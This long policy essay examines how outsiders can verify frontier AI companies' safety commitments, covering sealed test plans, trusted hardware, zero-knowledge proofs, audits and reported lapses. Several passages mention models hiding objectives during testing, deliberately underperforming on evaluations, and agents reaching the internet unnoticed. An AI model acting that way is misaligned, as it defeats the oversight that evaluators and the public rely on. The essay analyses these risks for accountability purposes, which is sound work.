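A notice period would give critics time to object before a change took effect. Anthropic has no minimum notice period, since version 3.4 of its policy lets it publish a new version on the day it comes into force. METR's template asks for only two weeks. If the safeguards for a finished model would take six months, a company with a two-week notice period could loosen its rule and wait two weeks instead. A stronger requirement would apply any loosened rule only to models that the company had not yet started to train. Anthropic could still have narrowed its security standard in May 2025 under that requirement, but the change would not have applied to Claude Opus 4.

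A notice clause would sometimes keep a mistaken rule in force. The damage would be smaller if companies could tighten rules at once, as OpenAI did with its monitoring in August, and had to wait only to loosen them. The clause would also have to cover changes to itself. Otherwise a company could delete it and then loosen the rule without waiting.

Another remedy is to require consent from someone with less to gain from a launch. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but does not need the Trust's agreement. However, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report if Anthropic wants to go ahead with a risky model largely because competitors' models are also dangerous. It is odd that the Trust can block such a decision but not a rewrite of the policy itself.

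The Trust has indirect control over the board. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that it can appoint four of the seven directors, while the founders effectively control the other three. But the seven co-founders, who each hold a stake worth more than $20 billion, can dissolve the Trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a fight over delaying a model, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their control. A formal veto over changes to the policy would still help, because dissolving a trust is slower and more conspicuous than editing a document. It would protect most against a quiet edit, and least if the founders were united and a great deal of money was at stake.

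Anthropic has also adopted rules that depend on what its competitors do, for models over its AI research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will also delay as needed to match its competitors if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds.

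When a company's promise depends on its rival's safeguards, it matters a great deal what the company must do when it lacks strong evidence about them. Suppose two companies each promise to adopt strong safeguards once they have strong evidence that the other has done so. If neither has them, neither ever has to act to keep its promise. If each instead promises to keep strong safeguards unless it has strong evidence that the other lacks them, both keep them until one is caught cheating. Anthropic moved from something like the second arrangement to something like the first. The second puts a careful company at a greater disadvantage if its rival cheats undetected, but only the second requires a company to keep its safeguards when it is unsure about its rival's.

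The last remedy is for companies to slow down together. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for this in September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia disagreed. A week later, Anthropic's deliberations over a new release showed that agreement in principle had not removed the pressure.

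*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) combined proposals for legislation with voluntary steps by Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

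So a company without a binding pause commitment can still choose to slow down, which counts against the fear that version 3.0 would end all restraint. But Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic adopted less than a quarter of the shorter figure. Nothing in the announcement prevents it from shortening the wait later. If companies adopted a wait jointly, a longer one would put each at less of a competitive disadvantage, but they would need some way to check on each other, because a competitor can see when Anthropic releases a model but not when its researchers start using one.

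## What makes a commitment checkable

Anthropic's promise of a 14-day wait is precise, but it is not checkable, because outsiders have no evidence of whether the company kept it.

A commitment can be checkable, transparent, enforceable or trustworthy without having any of the other three qualities. Suppose a company with a long record of broken promises says that it will publish some kind of report by 1 March. Anyone can check whether a report appears, although nobody can make the company publish it and the promise reveals little about the company's work. A company that publishes its whole framework and reasoning is transparent, but outsiders still can't check a promise to keep risk "acceptable". A confidential contract may let a customer sue a company that fails to protect its model's weights, but without a right to inspect the servers, the customer may never learn of a breach. A company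 that faithfully keeps a rule it has never disclosed is trustworthy, but outsiders have nothing to check.

The computer scientist Ed Felten, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Accountable Algorithms*, made a similar distinction for software that makes public decisions. He calls an algorithm transparent if the public knows what it is, and accountable if "a skeptical member of the public" can verify its output afterwards. *Accountable Algorithms* (2016) adds that oversight often needs only partial transparency. An organisation can use cryptography to link what it discloses to what it must keep secret, and so show that it applied a rule it had announced beforehand.

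*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) calls a safety claim "fragile" if no independent party can reproducibly check it, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support it. The paper stresses that a fragile claim can still be true and useful, but people tend to give it more weight than the evidence justifies.

### Six claims in one

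A company that says it followed its deployment rule is making at least six claims.

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | Who can see it today | Main obstacle for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| This text was in force on that date | Dated copies of every version, with a log of changes | Anyone, if the company keeps an archive | The company defines its own terms |
| The company fixed the test and pass mark before it saw the result | A test plan with a reliable date | Mostly the company's staff | Publishing the questions could spoil the test or help an attacker |
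| The model tested is the model in use | Matching fingerprints of the two sets of weights | The company's engineers | The weights are secret |
| The testers made a real effort | Logs, budgets, tools and an independent team's results | Staff, and any evaluators the company lets in | Logs can contain dangerous details and trade secrets |
| The company reported all the results | A register of every test that anyone started | The company's staff | Redactions, and internal models that outsiders don't know about |
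| The required safeguards are in place and work | Inspections of the systems and attacks on them | Anyone can attack a public chatbot, but only staff and invited testers see the rest | Details of the defences would help attackers |

All six claims have to be true. An outsider who is 90 percent sure of each one, and has no reason to think they are linked, would be only 53 percent sure that all six are true.

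The wording of a rule is the easiest part to establish. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, opens with a list of corrections made the next day, including the removal of a quotation that had come from a different model, so readers can tell which version was current on each day. But they may still disagree about what a text means. Fortune (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. The framework called for protections against a model's own misbehaviour if the model posed a high cybersecurity risk, and this one did. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra protections applied only when the risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, but it had not explained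 this until the safety report released with the model.

Researchers already have ways to show that they chose a test before seeing the result. The reporting checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes an item on whether evaluators published a verifiable, dated plan before building the evaluation. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a plan registered on 25 March 2026 for models that did not yet exist. The plan fixed the datasets, 11 test configurations, the rules for excluding results and the criteria for including future models. Six models later met those criteria, and the researchers tested them as planned. An AI company could register the tests in a deployment rule in the same way, since the rule also covers models that have not been built.

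A model in use can have the same name as a tested model but different weights. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview a month after the first one came out. The newer version completed Cooling Tower, a simulated cyberattack that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A finding that "Mythos Preview" could not do this would have been true only of the first version. The model in use can also be weaker than the one tested. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, note that a provider may quietly serve a smaller or more heavily compressed model than it advertises.

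Effort is harder to check because it is a matter of degree. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer suggests that a serious attempt at elicitation involves highly experienced researchers with time and resources. A company could document who did the work, for how long and with what computing budget. This would expose a token effort, but even a well-funded team can miss a technique that would have elicited more from the model. It would be better evidence if a second team tried independently and found no more capability.

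Selective reporting can make even a good test misleading. Suppose each run of a test has an independent 80 percent chance of flagging a dangerous model. If a company runs it five times, it has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one clean result, which it could publish alone. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which proposes a protocol for auditing AI research agents, addresses this by counting every audit started, including unfinished ones. Outsiders have no such count for AI companies' safety tests. Redactions create a similar problem. According to GovAI, Anthropic decides what to remove from its Risk Reports, and version 3.0 of its policy required an independent review of the redactions only if Anthropic considered them significant and the model met a very high bar for capability.

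Outsiders can show that a public safeguard fails by getting past it, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the safeguard works. They usually can't test weight security or the monitoring of internal models at all. Safeguards that depend on a model's good character are also hard to check because, as Seth and Sankarapu point out, a model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. They cite research in which measurements of a model's internal activity caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers, with false alarms on 1 percent of honest ones. But those researchers had access to the model's weights and internal activity, which independent evaluators generally don't get.

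### Precision and judgement

How easily a commitment can be checked depends heavily on its wording, as two invented examples show. Company A promises that, from 1 January 2027, it will test every new model before release using version 2 of a named 300-question virology test. If a model answers more than 40 percent of the questions correctly, the company will release it only with a filter that blocks 99 percent of a named set of 1,000 dangerous requests. Company B promises to "sufficiently minimise" the risk that its models will help someone make a biological weapon.

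Suppose each company releases a model that scores 43 percent, with a filter that blocks 970 of the 1,000 requests. Anyone with those two figures can tell that Company A has broken its promise, but Company B may or may not have. Critics can argue that 30 dangerous requests are too many to let through, and the company can answer that few people would ever find them, but no further fact about the model will settle what "sufficiently" means.

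Suppose that each model scores 38 percent but is very good at diagnosing failed experiments from photographs, which the test does not cover. Company A can release its model with no filter without breaking its promise, but Company B, if it is honest, has to add protection.

A precise rule is therefore easier to check, but it is also easier to satisfy with an unsafe model. Company A could train its model to do badly on questions that resemble the test, or tune its filter to the 1,000 listed requests. Even if the company doesn't game the test, the model may be dangerous in ways the test doesn't measure. Hundreds of US banks failed even though their capital ratio was precisely defined. A company that relies on judgement can respond to unexpected problems, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it judged carefully or had already decided to launch.

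Whether a precise test-based rule or one that relies on the company's judgement protects people better depends partly on how honestly the company would use its discretion. Suppose Company A's test catches 80 percent of dangerous models, and the company acts on the result 95 percent of the time because everyone would notice if it didn't. Its rule then stops 76 percent of dangerous models. Suppose Company B relies instead on experts who would catch 95 percent if they judged honestly. Its rule does better only if, more than 80 percent of the time, the experts judge honestly and the company follows their advice. If pressure to launch reduced that to 60 percent, the rule would stop only 57 percent of dangerous models. Outsiders can estimate how good a published test is, but they have little way of estimating how often a company's private judgement is honest. This is a reason to prefer the precise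 rule when no outsider can examine the judgement.

A company can also combine the test with expert judgment. A bad score always triggers the safeguards, and experts can still require them after a good score. This stops at least as many dangerous models as the test alone, though it will also hold back more harmless ones.

A company can let outsiders check how it reaches a judgement even if they can't check the judgement itself. It could promise that three named officials will each write an opinion at least ten days before a release, and that it will publish the opinions along with any dissent. Outsiders could then check that the officials wrote the opinions on time and compare the predictions in them with what happened later. A safety case can serve the same purpose if the company publishes enough of it.

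Finally, a rule can let the company depart from its planned test, as long as it announces the change and the reason before release. This protects against a bad test without letting the company switch tests unnoticed. Medical researchers have worked under a similar rule for years, and their record shows how it can fail.

### What registration did for clinical trials

A drug trial can measure dozens of outcomes, such as deaths, pain or days in hospital. If researchers choose which ones to report after seeing the data, they can present a lucky result as the main finding. Many countries therefore require them to register their outcomes in a public, dated record before the trial starts. Under CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines that hundreds of journals endorse, researchers may change the outcomes later but must disclose and explain the changes when they publish.

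In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked whether leading journals enforced this. They examined all 67 trials that five journals listed as CONSORT endorsers published over six weeks in late 2015. For each trial, they compared the outcomes in the published article with those in a protocol from before the trial began or, if they couldn't find one, a registry entry. Two researchers checked each trial, and a senior colleague then repeated the work. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the article declared the change.

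The articles left out 19 of the 97 primary outcomes, which the researchers had named as most important, and 367 of the 818 secondary outcomes. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new. Only about 14 percent of added outcomes came with the required declaration. Discrepancies that broke the guidelines appeared in 58 of the 67 trials.

The team wrote to the journals about all 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. *The Lancet* published most of its letters, after an average delay of 150 days. The editors of the *New England Journal* argued that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, but each comparison had taken the team one to seven hours.

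Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* defended judgement over strict registration, writing that pre-specification is important but "not an altar at which to worship", since the original outcomes can turn out to be poor ones. That can justify changing an outcome but not hiding the change, and researchers following CONSORT need only disclose it. Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes to their own study after it had begun, and said so in the article.

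The study did not establish how many of the trials reached wrong conclusions, and an undeclared change may be harmless. But it shows that a register works only if someone compares the plan with the report and someone with authority acts on the differences. Medicine had legal requirements, public registries and journals that had endorsed the standard, and most of the articles still did not meet it. An AI company that publishes its own results does not have to satisfy a journal editor. Still, Goldacre and colleagues could count the discrepancies only because dated plans existed, and most AI safety tests have no such plan that the public can see.

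### Sealing a test plan

A company may have good reasons to keep its plan secret before a test, especially if the plan contains questions about weapons. If it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the plan before the test, it can still prove later that it did not change the plan. A hash function produces this fingerprint by turning any digital file into one large number. OpenMined's *Structured Transparency Continued* explains that everyone who hashes the same document gets the same number, and that changing a single letter produces a completely different one.

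The company writes down the questions, the scoring method, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the pass mark in a file. It adds a long random number so that nobody can discover the contents by hashing likely plans. It then publishes the file's hash somewhere with a reliable date and runs the test. Afterwards it releases the file to the public, or only to a reviewer if the contents are dangerous. Anyone who receives the file can hash it and check that the result matches the published hash.

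A hash published before the evaluation supports the claim that the company fixed the test and pass mark in advance, and producing one takes almost no effort. The method is also mature. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of how language models handle conflicting information, hashed its hypotheses, data and scoring program before producing any results on each final test, and ran each test once. When the researchers found a flaw in their measurements in October 2026, they wrote a dated amendment and recorded that they had not yet read any results from the affected test. Anthropic has also published hashes to prove that it had found software flaws it could not yet safely describe, according to *Anthropic Just Launched Project Glasswing With Claude Mythos* on the blog VibeCodeHQ.

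A hash cannot show that the plan was good, or that the company had not already tried the test in private. The company could address the second concern by sealing the plan before it starts training the model. A company could also seal ten plans with different pass marks and later open only the one that suits its results. A public register would prevent this if it numbered every sealed plan and set a date for opening each.

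### Running the test in secure hardware

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) addresses the question of which model was tested. Its method uses a trusted execution environment, a shielded part of a computer that encrypts its memory and keeps out even the machine's owner. The environment contains a secret key that it can use to sign statements about the software it is running.

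The hardware starts up with software that the company and the auditor have both approved, and issues a signed statement to prove it. Both check the signature. The company then uploads its model in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with the test program and questions, so neither sees the other's secrets. The hardware hashes all three, runs the test, and signs a statement linking the hashes to the score. This second statement goes into a public log.

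When a user later connects, the model again runs in secure hardware. The hardware compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement that the model with that score produced it. This directly supports the claim that the model tested is the model in use. If the company also loaded its misuse filter into the hardware, the statement could show that the filter was running, though not that it worked.

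The method can also be tied to the text of a rule. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes that a public agency sign and publish the hashes of its approved model, scoring criteria and instructions when it adopts a policy. An independent verifier then compares the hardware's statement with the published hashes, so the agency can't quietly change the criteria later.

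Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters (individual weights), which they compressed to fit. Running it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor, and it produced 1.84 tokens a second instead of 202. At that speed, a single attempt of 10 million tokens, roughly the number AISI found necessary for some hacking tasks, would take 63 days instead of 14 hours. Much of the difference arose because the secure hardware had no graphics processor. They expected that a version with one might cost only five times as much as ordinary use. At the time, however, secure graphics processors could not work together to run a model too large for one of them.

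The compressed model also answered 51.4 percent of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 percent for the full version on the graphics processor. A lower score is a particular problem in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because a company could get valid certification that a weakened copy had passed.

The basic hardware is already on sale, but AI companies' customers generally can't use it to check a model. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google and Amazon both sold secure computing, but neither offered this kind of proof to users of its main AI model service. Anyone relying on this method must also trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to attack several such products.

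### Proving a result with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers that went into it, so there is no need to trust a manufacturer. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied this to test results in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*.

Their system translates the model's calculations into a long list of equations and publishes a hash of the model's weights. The company runs the model on the test questions in the normal way and records each question and answer. For each pair, it then produces a proof that weights with the published hash gave that answer to that question. Anyone can check the proofs and work out the score without learning the weights.

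A user who later doubts an answer can challenge the company to prove that it came from the same weights. The company doesn't have to prove every answer. If it secretly used a different model for 5 percent of them, 60 random challenges would have a 95 percent chance of catching it, as long as the company had to keep records and could not predict which answers users would challenge.

Proofs are quick to check but very slow to produce. In 2024, South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds to prove one step of a language model with only 250,000 parameters, and they did not consider the system usable for frontier models. Later systems handle much larger models. Xia and colleagues report that one takes 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving the answers to 322 multiple-choice questions, the length of the Virology Capabilities Test, would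 take about three days if each answer were one letter.

Long answers are harder to prove because a model makes a separate pass for each token. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of 18 days to prove an answer of 2,000 tokens this way, plus 23 days to generate the cryptographic commitments. That estimate now looks too pessimistic, because a company can commit to its weights once and reuse the commitment in later audits (*zkLLMPoT*, 2026), and newer systems prove a whole answer together. One proves up to 174 tokens a minute, though only for a model with 124 million parameters, and would need about 40 days for an attempt of 10 million tokens. Attestable, a vendor, reports 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters, which would cut the time to about two days. But a company would have to repeat the work for many tasks and attempts, on a frontier model that may be far larger.

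Faster methods give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares its method with one that took 388 seconds to prove a calculation by a 7-billion-parameter model. The faster method commits to the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals small parts of it for checking. But it depends on the assumption that different models leave distinguishable traces, whereas the slower method relies on standard cryptography. The faster method may be good enough for routine checks on which model a company is serving, with full proofs reserved for disputed results.

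South and colleagues acknowledge that a certified result "is only as useful as the evaluation itself". A proof would be just as valid if the test were poor, the token budget were too small, or the model recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. Sealed plans, secure hardware and mathematical proofs can therefore provide strong evidence of when a company chose a test and which model took it, but much weaker evidence that the testers tried hard or that the safeguards work. They also cover only the models a company submits. A company could prove that its public model had passed while its staff used a stronger one that nobody outside knew about.

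## What outsiders have found in the published record

AI companies rarely seal their test plans or prove their results, so outsiders mostly rely on what the companies choose to publish. They can read the frameworks and system cards, compare versions and check dates.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the research organisation SaferAI, is the most detailed assessment of the frameworks. Its researchers took their criteria from an earlier proposal for adapting risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. The 65 weighted criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them against a stated limit, reducing them, and governing the whole process. The researchers scored twelve companies on each criterion from 0 to 100 percent, supported the scores with quotations and reasons, and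 gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will".

Anthropic scored 34 percent overall, OpenAI 33 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The researchers meant the criteria to be aspirational, because AI companies have had far less time to develop these practices than airlines have. But they calculated that a company would score 54 percent by copying the best existing text on every criterion.

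This suggests that companies could commit to much more than they do, although some of the best text comes from companies that may never have to act on it. For example, G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 percent for promising yearly external audits, but it does not build the most capable models. (SaferAI disclosed that it had helped to write G42's framework, which came third overall.)

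Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for dangers outside the categories they had already listed, and the other three scored at most 10 percent. No company stated what probability of severe harm it would accept, or set a numerical standard for its misuse safeguards, such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks. The median score for protections against losing control of a model was 6 percent. Every company scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, which would have helped outsiders check many of the companies' other promises.

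The researchers also found commitments that had weakened. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework gave an example of "substantially" faster AI progress, twice the pace of 2020 to 2024, but the next version left it out. In February 2025, xAI's draft framework committed it to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August, the company said only that it "may" show outside red teams unredacted versions of its publications. Neither company clearly justified its change, so readers can't tell whether it had learned something or just wanted more freedom.

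SaferAI's researchers concluded that the frameworks currently do more to help companies develop their own practices than to help others hold them to account, because the wording is often too vague for readers to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

This study scores documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. The researchers accept this limitation, and Anthropic's scores illustrate it. Anthropic got 100 percent for stating how often it would test its models, even though it had missed the testing interval in an earlier version of its policy and then doubled the interval. It got 75 percent for its description of elicitation, although it had admitted in 2024 that some of its tests lacked basic techniques.

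The scores are therefore a poor guide to how safely a company behaves. The objection weakens the finding about vagueness much less. If a company promises only that it "may consider" a pause, it cannot break the promise, so even a study of its conduct could not show whether it had kept it.

### Checking promises against conduct

The most systematic check of companies' conduct covers an older set of promises. Starting in July 2023, sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments at the White House's request, on topics such as red-teaming, the security of model weights and public reporting. Most were general promises rather than if-then commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies themselves had published by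 the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every question, and the whole team settled disagreements.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13 percent. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. Only the lower figure is possible. The commitment had three questions and no company got full marks, so the other five companies could have raised the average to at most 21 percent.

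A zero in this study means the researchers found insufficient public evidence, not that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. But secrecy probably doesn't explain all the zeros, since at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of the three security questions.

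Some of the high scores are also less impressive than they look. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. All sixteen got credit for reporting their models' capabilities, which they have a commercial reason to do anyway. The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 answers, and Wang and colleagues blame much of this on the wording of the commitments.

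The promises companies made in Seoul in 2024 are closer to the subject because they required each signatory to publish a framework with thresholds by a fixed date. Shortly after that date, The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the promise. It also credited many of the published policies with addressing serious dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

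Even the number of signatories without a framework depends on what counts as one. METR reported in December 2025 that four more companies had joined the original sixteen signatories and that twelve companies had published policies, which leaves eight without one. SaferAI lists only six signatories that had failed to publish.

Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral AI failed. The best grade for a safety framework was a B-minus. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises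 to pause unilaterally.

The overall grades are weak evidence of whether a company followed its deployment rule, because they also cover subjects such as watermarks, whistleblowing and military work. Each expert could weight the evidence differently, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential. The experts also depended on the companies for most of their information. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the grades are based largely on public material, supplemented by a survey that four of the nine companies did not answer.

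OpenAI's grade shows what this kind of evidence can miss. The experts ranked the company first for risk assessment, partly because of its broad range of tests. They could not have taken into account the warning signs that OpenAI's staff had seen in late May, just before the deadline for evidence, because the public learned of them only after the break-in at Hugging Face in July.

SaferAI, Wang and colleagues, and the institute's experts all put Anthropic and OpenAI at or near the top. But all three studies give higher scores to companies that publish a lot, so their agreement is weaker evidence about safety than three independent confirmations would be.

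### Late and missing reports

Journalists and campaigners have had more success with a simpler check: whether a report came out with the model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported that this appeared to break promises Google had made to the White House and at an international summit. Google published a short card 22 days after the release, according to TIME, and added detailed test results on 28 April, 34 days after the release. The detailed results showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking.

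Google first explained that the release was "experimental", although it had already offered the model to all its free users. It later called the accusation that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of a breach of trust. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that AISI and other outsiders had tested the model. But Google told TIME that it had given AISI the model only after the release.

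PauseAI, the campaign group behind the letter, made two charges in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. It argued that the late report broke the spirit of a promise to assess risks before deployment, and that Google's silence about its testers directly broke a promise to explain how outsiders such as governments were involved. The second charge is stronger, because Google did not say whether AISI had been involved until five months after the release, even though reporters had asked in April. The late report does not show that the assessment was late, since Google could have assessed the model before release and published the results afterwards, and its promise to report publicly had no deadline.

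In 2025, OpenAI was also late to publish its report on Deep Research, a tool that compiles information from the web. The report came out 22 days after the tool, though the company said it had tested the tool rigorously. In April, it released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson said in TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", and the company pointed out that its reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. This argument is reasonable, and outsiders can check the benchmark scores, but OpenAI still decides which of its models need a report.

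xAI's case is more serious. The company released Grok 4 in July 2025 and had published no safety report by late August, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Its draft framework had also set specific capability thresholds. SaferAI's researchers cite evidence that Grok 4 exceeded those for hacking, and xAI left them out of the final version, published a month after the model's release. Outsiders could notice this because the draft was specific enough to compare with test results. But it was only a draft, so xAI had not clearly broken a rule in force.

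### Untested configurations

A system card may not cover the strongest version of a model. In March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more powerful GPT-5.4 Pro, but published a card only for Thinking. The forum post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for many dangerous tasks, and that OpenAI had released it without any safety tests that its authors knew of. They later added that Pro versions had lacked their own cards since at least o3-pro, and that others had already noticed.

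OpenAI explained in the GPT-5 system card why it did not repeat most safety tests on the model's Pro version. Pro was the Thinking version run with more parallel computation, so OpenAI judged Thinking's safety results to be "strong proxies" for Pro's. It made an exception for biology, because the extra computation could raise the scores and Thinking was already near the High threshold.

The exception is sensible, but it shows why the general argument isn't enough. A model that solves a task in 20 percent of attempts will succeed 89 percent of the time if it can make ten independent attempts and recognise a correct answer. A test of the ordinary version therefore covers the Pro version only if the testers allowed for this improvement, or if the ordinary version scored too low for the extra computation to take it over the threshold. The missing card shows that OpenAI did not publish separate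 results for GPT-5.4 Pro, but not whether the company ran tests privately or had good reason to skip them.

### Lapses that companies disclosed

In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of its first year under its own policy. It listed four ways it had fallen short of the full letter of the rules and explained each one.

| Lapse | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|
| It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline | The extra time improved elicitation |
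| It replaced the test of autonomous ability named in the policy without updating the policy | The policy was ambiguous, and the new test was better |
| Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques | The risk of seriously underestimating the models was low |
| Tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer | Nobody could yet predict the buffer confidently, so it used observations and rough predictions |

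The three-day delay is the clearest breach but probably the least important, since a few days are unlikely to change a test's result. The missing elicitation matters much more. The missing techniques included best-of-N sampling, in which testers let a model answer several times and keep the best answer, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which they ask the model to reason step by step before it answers. Anthropic had recorded these gaps in an internal report, so its staff knew about a weakness that a reader of the published results could easily have missed.

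Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded from them that it needed better tracking of compliance and more flexible rules.

The cases in this section and earlier ones differ in who was able to discover the problem:

| Kind of problem | Example | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|
| Missing report | GPT-4.1, Grok 4 | Journalists and researchers |
| Late report | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Journalists and campaigners |
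| Weakened wording | Google DeepMind's missing figure for faster AI progress | SaferAI |
| Disputed reading of a rule | Safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | The Midas Project |
| Weak test | Anthropic's missing elicitation techniques | Anthropic |
| Missed warning | OpenAI's agents reaching the internet in May 2026 | OpenAI, after the break-in at Hugging Face |

Outsiders are good at finding problems that are visible in the public record, such as a missing model card or a changed sentence in a company's rule. They rarely catch weak tests or wrong judgments, because a published score looks much the same whether or not the testers worked hard. So of the six claims a company makes when it says it followed its rule, outsiders can check the one about the rule's text far better than the ones about testing.

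Ranking companies by their known lapses can penalize those that look for lapses and disclose them. Anthropic had four more on its record after October 2024 because it reviewed its own compliance and published what it found, while a company that never did such a review would have had none to report. A fairer ranking would give credit for publishing a review, especially one that includes mistakes outsiders could not have found. It should not treat the review as complete, since the company decides what goes into it.

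## Outside evaluators, auditors and insiders

Outsiders who have only published documents rarely catch weak tests or wrong judgments, but people with access to the company have a better chance. An evaluator tests the model, an auditor checks whether the company did what it said it did, and an insider works at the company and reports what happens there. One organisation can both evaluate and audit. METR, for example, tests new models and reviews companies' safety reports.

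An evaluator can show that a company's testers did not try hard enough, by getting better results from the same model. But an evaluator who uses the model through an ordinary interface can't tell whether customers will get the same version, or whether the company left out some of its own results. An auditor can answer these questions with test logs, dated plans and records of the release decision. Auditors may still never hear about a model or warning that nobody mentions to them. Staff may know about it, as some OpenAI staff knew in May 2026 that agents were reaching the internet. But most employees see only part of a company, and they risk their jobs if they speak publicly.

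### Levels of access and assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The costs are the paper's very rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor can examine | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model through an interface, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | We found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to elicit; differences between documents and practice |
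| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of logs, computing records, records of decisions, staff in several departments | We reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs |
| 3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Every model, process and decision, including internal safety messages | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception |
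| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, the hardware itself, unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways to cheat |

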